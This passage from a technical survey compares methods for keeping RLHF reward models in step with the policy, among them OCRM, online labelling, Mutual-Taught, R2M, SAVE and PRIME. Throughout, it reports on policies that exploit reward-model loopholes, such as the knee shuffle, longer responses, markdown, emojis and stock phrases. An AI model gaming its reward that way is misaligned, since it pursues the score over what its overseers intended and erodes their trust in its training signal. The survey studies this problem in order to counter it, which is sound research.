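The corrected rewards also passed a relearning test, in which new policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved further but the blood-sugar policy got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used to repair the reward. This makes the reward less useful with a stronger optimiser, which may reach the same loopholes in fewer steps. Because the hand-written reward already contained information about the goal, these results are weaker evidence about rewards learned from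 preferences alone.

Sapora and colleagues come closer to separating old behaviour from current behaviour, though with demonstrations instead of preferences. They tried a buffer that kept trajectories from all past policies, and random resets that occasionally replaced the policy with a beginner. The table shows how well the final reward correlated with the true one when five policies trained in parallel:

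| Training | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.14 |
| With the buffer | 0.43 |
| With resets | 0.63 |
| Full method, with both and a penalty on large weights | 0.67 |
| Full method without the buffer | 0.57 |
| Full method without resets | 0.25 |

The buffer helped, but resets helped more. The full method without resets did worse than the standard method with only the buffer, so the gains are not additive. The correlations cover only states that the training policies visited and do not measure how well each variant's reward trains a new policy. The buffer may also help for a reason specific to imitation, by making the reward depend less on the latest policy.

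Still, resets may plausibly do more than a buffer, which preserves the mistakes that earlier policies made under earlier rewards. After a reset, a new policy learns from scratch under the current reward and may find a loophole, such as the knee shuffle, that no earlier policy had a reason to try. That behaviour then enters the training data while the reward model can still learn from it.

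## How is the reward model kept in step with the policy in language-model training?

Language-model training usually collects all the preference labels first, fits the reward model once and never updates it. This schedule worked badly in the 2017 experiments but works better for language models, partly because the policy is already competent when reinforcement learning starts, and partly because a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead update the reward model during training, using old labels, new labels or the policy's own responses. Most of the papers on these methods report better policies, but usually as judged by another model, and their main results don't include how much the rewards change between updates.

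### From segments to responses

In most of this work, a prompt $x$ replaces the state, and the policy's whole response $y$ replaces the action. The reward model takes both as input and outputs a single score for the response, $\hat r(x,y)$. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns their two scores into the probability $P[y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x]$ that the labeller prefers the first. The formula no longer adds up rewards over steps, so training the reward model doesn't require working out which step the labeller liked.

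Training has three stages. First, a language model learns to imitate example responses and becomes the starting model. Second, the starting model writes pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and the reward model learns from these comparisons. Third, reinforcement learning trains the policy, beginning from the starting model, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave more of the reward undetermined than comparisons between Walker clips did, because the reward model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. Some algorithms cancel these constants. RLOO, for example, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each score the average score of the others. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.5, and it still has 1.5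 if all three scores rise by 5. GRPO, also common, compares responses within a group too. Neither algorithm trains a critic, so neither has value estimates that become outdated when the reward changes.

Distribution shift remains because the labels describe the starting model's responses, but the reward model has to score the policy's responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists patterns that policies learn to exploit, including longer responses, markdown formatting, emojis and certain phrases.

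### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual protection is a penalty on the difference between the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_1$. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely write. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

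$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses. The reward model has no labels for it and mistakenly scores it 5, while everything else scores 2. The best policy writes the nonsense 0.04% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 77% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. A strong enough penalty therefore makes a fixed reward model usable, because it keeps the policy away from the rare responses that the labels are least likely to cover.

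The penalty works less well against mistakes about common responses. If 20% of the starting model's summaries are too long and the reward model overrates these by 1, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ writes summaries that are too long 65% of the time. The penalty also limits rare improvements as much as rare mistakes. Even if the reward of 5 for the one-in-a-million response were correct, the policy would write it only 0.04% of the time.

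### Reweighting the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to make the old labels fit the new policy. Its argument applies to reward models that can't represent the true reward exactly. Suppose the best length for a summary is 40 words, and the reward model can only score a summary by multiplying its length by a single weight. The starting model writes 20 to 35 words, so labellers prefer the longer of its summaries, and the fitted weight is positive. Once the policy writes summaries of around 60 words, labellers would prefer the shorter ones, and the best weight for these summaries is negative. Collecting more labels on the starting model's summaries would still produce a positive weight.

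The fitted reward is a statistically inconsistent estimate of the best reward for the current policy, because it doesn't approach that reward as the number of labels grows. The policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, depends on the reward, so it is generally inconsistent too. In the example, it keeps making summaries longer. A reward model that could represent the rise and fall with length would avoid the problem if it were trained on labels for summaries of all lengths.

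The proposed method, OCRM, refits the reward model to the old labels but gives each labelled pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two responses, the pair's loss is multiplied by nine. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, even though nobody has labelled such pairs. In the summary example, the few pairs of long summaries in the old data would dominate the fit and make the weight on length negative.

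The drawback of reweighting is high variance, because a few pairs can determine the whole fit. If the policy has become 10% more likely to write each token (a word or piece of a word) in a pair of 50-token responses, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it has become 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so a largest weight of 100 means the same guarantee needs 10,000 times as many labels. Reweighting also can't help with responses that don't appear in the old data.

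In the language experiments, OCRM therefore flattens the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, among other adjustments. A weight of 13,800 becomes 1.01, and one of 0.00003 becomes 0.99. A pair would have to become $e^{200}$ times less likely before its weight fell to 0.82, so the refitted reward model is close to one fitted with equal weights.

The experiments used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses from the starting model, and was later used to measure how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response. OCRM trained the policy in three stages of 100,000 samples each and refitted the reward model between stages. The experiments compared OCRM with ordinary PPO training (GRPO for the largest model) and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

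| Policy and task | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. In a further test, GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied both the labels and the final judgements. OCRM won 70.4% of its comparisons, and PPO won 57.0%.

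Much of this gain may come from a change to the penalty rather than from the reward model. At each new stage, OCRM also moves the penalty's reference point from the starting model to the latest policy. In a single-run ablation on summaries, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5%, and full OCRM reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without changing the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the standard deviations between runs in the main experiment, which were 1.7 to 2.9 points. The paper's main ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of the reweighting.

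Moving the reference point does not simply amount to a weaker penalty. Tuning $\beta$ improved PPO but did not bring it level with OCRM.

The clearest support for the weights themselves comes from a toy task with a two-dimensional action and a reward model of only four hidden units. In this task, the program used the weights without flattening them. OCRM got close to the best policy in three stages, while the policy trained on the first reward model stopped improving.

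The paper also found that refitting the reward more often made the policy worse. OCRM resets PPO's value network whenever the reward changes, and the paper suggests that frequent refits leave the policy learning from inaccurate values too much of the time. Soft actor-critic has the same problem when its critic lags behind a new reward.

### Fresh labels after every batch

Reweighting is a substitute for asking the labeller about new responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, do ask, and they update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers. The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model, and the reward model starts from the same network with a new output layer. Their online algorithm repeats these steps:

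1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The labeller compares two randomly chosen responses to each prompt.
3. The program updates the reward model on the 64 answers.
4. The program updates the policy on the labelled pairs and on the responses that the new reward model scores highest and lowest.
5. The policy writes responses to 64 more prompts, and the program updates it again using only the reward model's scores.

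For a pair $y, y'$, the policy update multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by

$$P[y \succ y' \mid x] - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

Without $\epsilon$, a response that the reward model gives a 70% chance of beating its rival gets a signal of +0.2, and the rival gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add $\epsilon$, a small positive number they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15.

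Asghari and colleagues added the nudge because, with earlier online algorithms, the win rate rises for a while and then collapses as training continues. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also avoids it, but both gave worse final policies than the nudge. They show the effect in a plot but don't explain the mechanism. One plausible reason is that training can lower the log-probability of a response without limit, and the probability removed from it can go to any other text, including nonsense. The nudge shifts training towards making the policy's own responses more likely.

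The collapse happened even though fresh labels kept arriving, so an up-to-date reward model is evidently not enough to make joint learning stable. In the earlier Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, fresh labels kept reward hacking temporary. Here, a change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse.

The online algorithm also has a penalty, which pulls the policy towards a running average of its recent parameters rather than towards the starting model. The reference point therefore follows the policy, as in OCRM.

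The full method also selects which pairs of responses to label. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, trains each on the same labels, and selects the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most. This is disagreement sampling with a much larger ensemble, although the extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the method selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" and avoided the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

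Asghari and colleagues compared this with three alternatives:

- **Offline training** takes all its labels from the starting model.
- **Periodic training** collects 25,600 labels at a time from the latest policy, then retrains both models from their initial parameters on all the labels so far.
- **Online training** uses the steps above with randomly chosen pairs.

All three methods that collected labels during training did much better than offline training. With question selection, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as 200,000 labels offline. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match a billion offline labels. This projection extends curves fitted to at most about 200,000 labels, and the offline curve rises so slowly that a small error in its slope would enormously change the projected number of offline labels.

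The preference labels in these experiments came from a simulator, not from people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It sampled its labels with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulator then judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts, so the results show how efficiently the policy learned the simulator's preferences. If the simulator overrates long answers, a more efficient learner will start producing them sooner, and the evaluation will count that as a success.

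### When newer responses count as better

The remaining methods train the reward model on the policy's responses without asking for new labels. This is risky because the reward model can come to approve of whatever the policy writes. The OCRM experiments included a method of this kind, which sampled responses from the current policy and retrained the reward model on synthetic labels for them. It did worse than PPO in three of the four settings tested. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it won 57.1% on average against PPO's 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs. (The OCRM researchers had to write their own version of it.)

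*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) labels the reward model's training pairs according to which policy is newer. The policy first trains with DPO on its own responses, ranked by the current reward model. The old and new policies then answer the same prompts, and the method labels the new policy's response as better. The reward model trains on these pairs, and the policy trains again on the updated reward model's rankings.

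Mutual-Taught labels the policy's latest behaviour as good, the reverse of adversarial imitation. If the policy has improved, the labels are mostly right. But if it has only learned to write longer answers because the reward model overrates length, training on the labels makes the reward model overrate length even more.

Four safeguards limit the drift:

- **Choosing a checkpoint.** The program keeps the version of the new policy that most often beats the old one on 2,000 fixed prompts, and stops if none wins at least 60% of the time.
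- **Filtering.** It discards a pair if the old reward model scores the newer response lower by at least one standard deviation of its scores.
- **Mixing.** Some of the training pairs carry labels from the original reward model.
- **Restarting.** Each round of reward training starts from the original reward model, so changes to its parameters do not accumulate.

The first two safeguards use the reward model to check the policy that has just trained on it. They can catch a policy that has become worse by the reward model's standard, but not one that has learned to exploit the reward model. The mixed labels keep some of the original reward model's judgement but also its mistakes. When the reward model trained only on these labels, the policy's scores fell by 6.3 and 3.5 points on the two benchmarks below.

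The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, an 8-billion-parameter reward model and about 60,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers. Mutual-Taught raised this rate from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, although it trained the policy on all the prompts and Mutual-Taught used only two-thirds of them for the policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions also judged by GPT-4, the win rate was 38.4% for Mutual-Taught and 34.7% for repeated DPO.

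Shi and colleagues also tested the reward model on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs from outside the training loop. Average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while small changes in the other three categories cancelled out.

The final reward also worked for a different policy. Shi and colleagues used it to rank responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct, then trained that model with DPO. The trained model's length-controlled win rate was 46.8%, compared with 42.0% using the original reward model. This resembles a relearning test, except that the new policy had already been trained to follow instructions. A second round on the same prompts, starting again from the original models, improved both models further. However, Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited repetition could lead to over-optimisation.

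### Reading the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method of Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model a new kind of input. As a language model processes a response, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers for every token, called hidden states. R2M passes the last layer's hidden states from the policy to the reward model, where an attention layer picks out the useful parts and combines them with the reward model's own features. The original features get the weight

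$$\omega(t) = \max\left(\tfrac12\cos\frac{\pi t}{T} + \tfrac12,\ \Omega\right),$$

and the features from the policy get the rest. Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $\Omega$ is a fixed minimum. The policy's features count for nothing at the start and, if $\Omega$ is small enough, for half at the midpoint.

The motivation is that hidden states carry information about preferences. Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

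After each policy update, R2M trains only the reward model's attention layer and reward head. The reward model scores a group of responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response is labeled as preferred to the lowest for a preference loss. A second loss widens the score gap between the best-scoring responses and the rest of the group. Because the labels come from the reward model's own ranking, the preference loss always pushes the two labeled responses' scores further apart, which strengthens the mistake when the ranking is wrong.

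The reward model's structure provides most of the protection against drift. Its frozen part keeps what it learned from real labels, and that part's features always have a weight of at least $\Omega$. No new judgement comes from outside the loop.

Even so, R2M improved results on outside measures. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% with RLOO and 34.5% with R2M. Updating only the reward head, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states must contain useful information. On summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but self-labelling alone, with only the head updated, lowered it to 66.9%.

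Huang and colleagues also tested the reward model on held-out preference pairs. Its accuracy was 72.3% before they added the new input, 69.2% with the untrained attention layer and 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. These accuracies are better evidence against drift than the rising reward during training, which they also report as a good sign, because a reward model trained to spread its scores could produce higher rewards even if the responses did not improve.

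The gains were smaller when another group tried the method. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added R2M to GRPO for two Qwen policies in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. The length-controlled win rate rose from 16.3% to 17.5% for one policy and from 51.7% to 52.0% for the other. The group used different reward and reference models, so this is not an exact replication.

### Comparing each response with an expected score

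Wang and colleagues object to pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, because both may be equally good. In one example, the policy had to name the topic of a passage. "Color cinematography" scored 7.469 and "Color motion-picture photography" scored 7.719. Both are right, but training on the pair teaches the reward model to prefer one phrasing to the other.

The paper's own method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, the anchor, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above the anchor become positive examples, and those below it become negative ones. Training pushes the two groups' scores away from the anchor in opposite directions, then refits the anchor to the average score of the sampled responses. In the example, the anchor was 5.375, so both answers counted as positive and the program did not contrast them with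 each other.

But those two answers were the highest- and lowest-scoring in their group, so the true average lay between them, more than 2 points above the anchor. An accurate anchor would also have fallen between them, even though both answers were correct. SAVE's filter would prevent this early in training by dropping responses too close to the anchor. With the published settings, a response must at first differ from the anchor by at least 1.1, but this threshold falls to zero halfway through training. After that, a more accurate anchor would make SAVE more likely to turn equally good answers into opposite examples.

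The result from one comparison method supports this worry. When the group's actual average replaced the learned anchor, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 76.0% to about 69%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the learned anchor is essential. But training pushes the anchor towards that same average, so SAVE may depend on the anchor not fitting the average too closely.

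SAVE raised average accuracy to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with the other. Training on more of the usual fixed preference data gave 76.4%, and pairing the highest and lowest scores gave 76.0% and 76.1%. Freezing the policy, so that its responses did not change as the reward model learned, reduced SAVE's averages to 76.4% and 76.5%. New behaviour from the policy therefore seems to help, but the differences are small, and about two-thirds of the larger one came from one benchmark, JudgeBench.

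SAVE limits drift mainly by starting with a good reward model and making very small updates. Wang and colleagues' theory treats the policy as an opponent that searches for the reward model's mistakes, and assumes that the self-supervised loss rises when the policy finds more of them. The theory does not show that anything else limits drift, because a confident mistake can have a low loss. If the reward model scores every long answer well above the anchor and every short one well below it, the loss is low whether or not long answers are better.

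The strongest evidence for SAVE is a relearning test. Wang and colleagues froze the improved reward model and trained a fresh policy on it. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were as follows:

| Policy | GRPO, original reward | Trained jointly with SAVE | Fresh policy, final SAVE reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

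The fresh policies did better than the jointly trained ones, as on the Quadruped with REED, so the HalfCheetah result does not hold for every kind of joint learning. But the fresh policies here started from the same instruction-following models, so none had to use the reward to learn from scratch, with early failures like the HalfCheetah's first falls.

### Checking the answer

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response succeeded, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. PRIME, a method from 2025, uses these outcomes to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a response and not just its end. The training needs no labels on individual steps. Wang and colleagues describe PRIME as alternating between updating the policy and updating the reward model.

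The outcome check gives PRIME a protection that the self-labelling methods lack, because the policy can't change which answer is correct. If a new style of reasoning scores well but leads to wrong answers, the next update can lower its reward. But one outcome, like the label on a Walker segment, can't show which steps deserve the credit, so the step rewards could still be wrong or change between updates.

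This protection is available only where outcomes can be checked. When Wang and colleagues trained their two policies with PRIME for open-ended instructions, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 15.4% to 12.2% and from 50.0% to 43.4%. They attribute the drop to the lack of clearly right and wrong answers. The drop is only weak evidence about how well PRIME works in mathematics.

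### How these methods compare with REED

None of the language-model methods divides the work as REED does, with unlabelled data training only the encoder and labels deciding what is good.

| Method | What its updates change | What decides which behaviour is better |
|---|---|---|
| REED | The encoder, from next states; the reward function, from labels | The labeller |
| OCRM | The reward model, refitted between stages | The old labels, reweighted |
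| Asghari and colleagues | The reward model, after every 64 labels | New answers from a simulated labeller |
| Mutual-Taught | The reward model, retrained from its original version | The order of the policies, with some labels from the original reward model |
| R2M | The attention layer and reward head only | The reward model's own highest and lowest scores |
| SAVE | The encoder, reward head and anchor | The reward model's own scores, relative to the anchor |
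| PRIME | A reward model for steps | A check of the outcome |

R2M does nearly the opposite of REED. It freezes the encoder and trains the reward head on unlabelled responses, so the unlabelled data change the reward directly. Its reward also depends on the policy's hidden states, so a policy update can change the score for the same response to the same prompt even if the reward model has not changed. Metcalf and colleagues designed REED's network to avoid this kind of dependence on the policy.

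Mutual-Taught and SAVE also expose the reward model to the policy's latest responses, but they attach a guessed judgement to each one, so they resemble the pseudo-label methods for robots more than they resemble REED. Because of these guesses, we can't tell from their results whether exposure alone would help.

These papers do not report reward stability in their main results. The closest measurement is Huang and colleagues' plot of the average reward on test prompts every five steps. The policy generates new responses each time, so the curve reflects changes in both the reward model and the responses it scores. Higher benchmark accuracy does not show that rewards are stable either, because two reward models can rank the same share of pairs correctly and still disagree about many individual responses.
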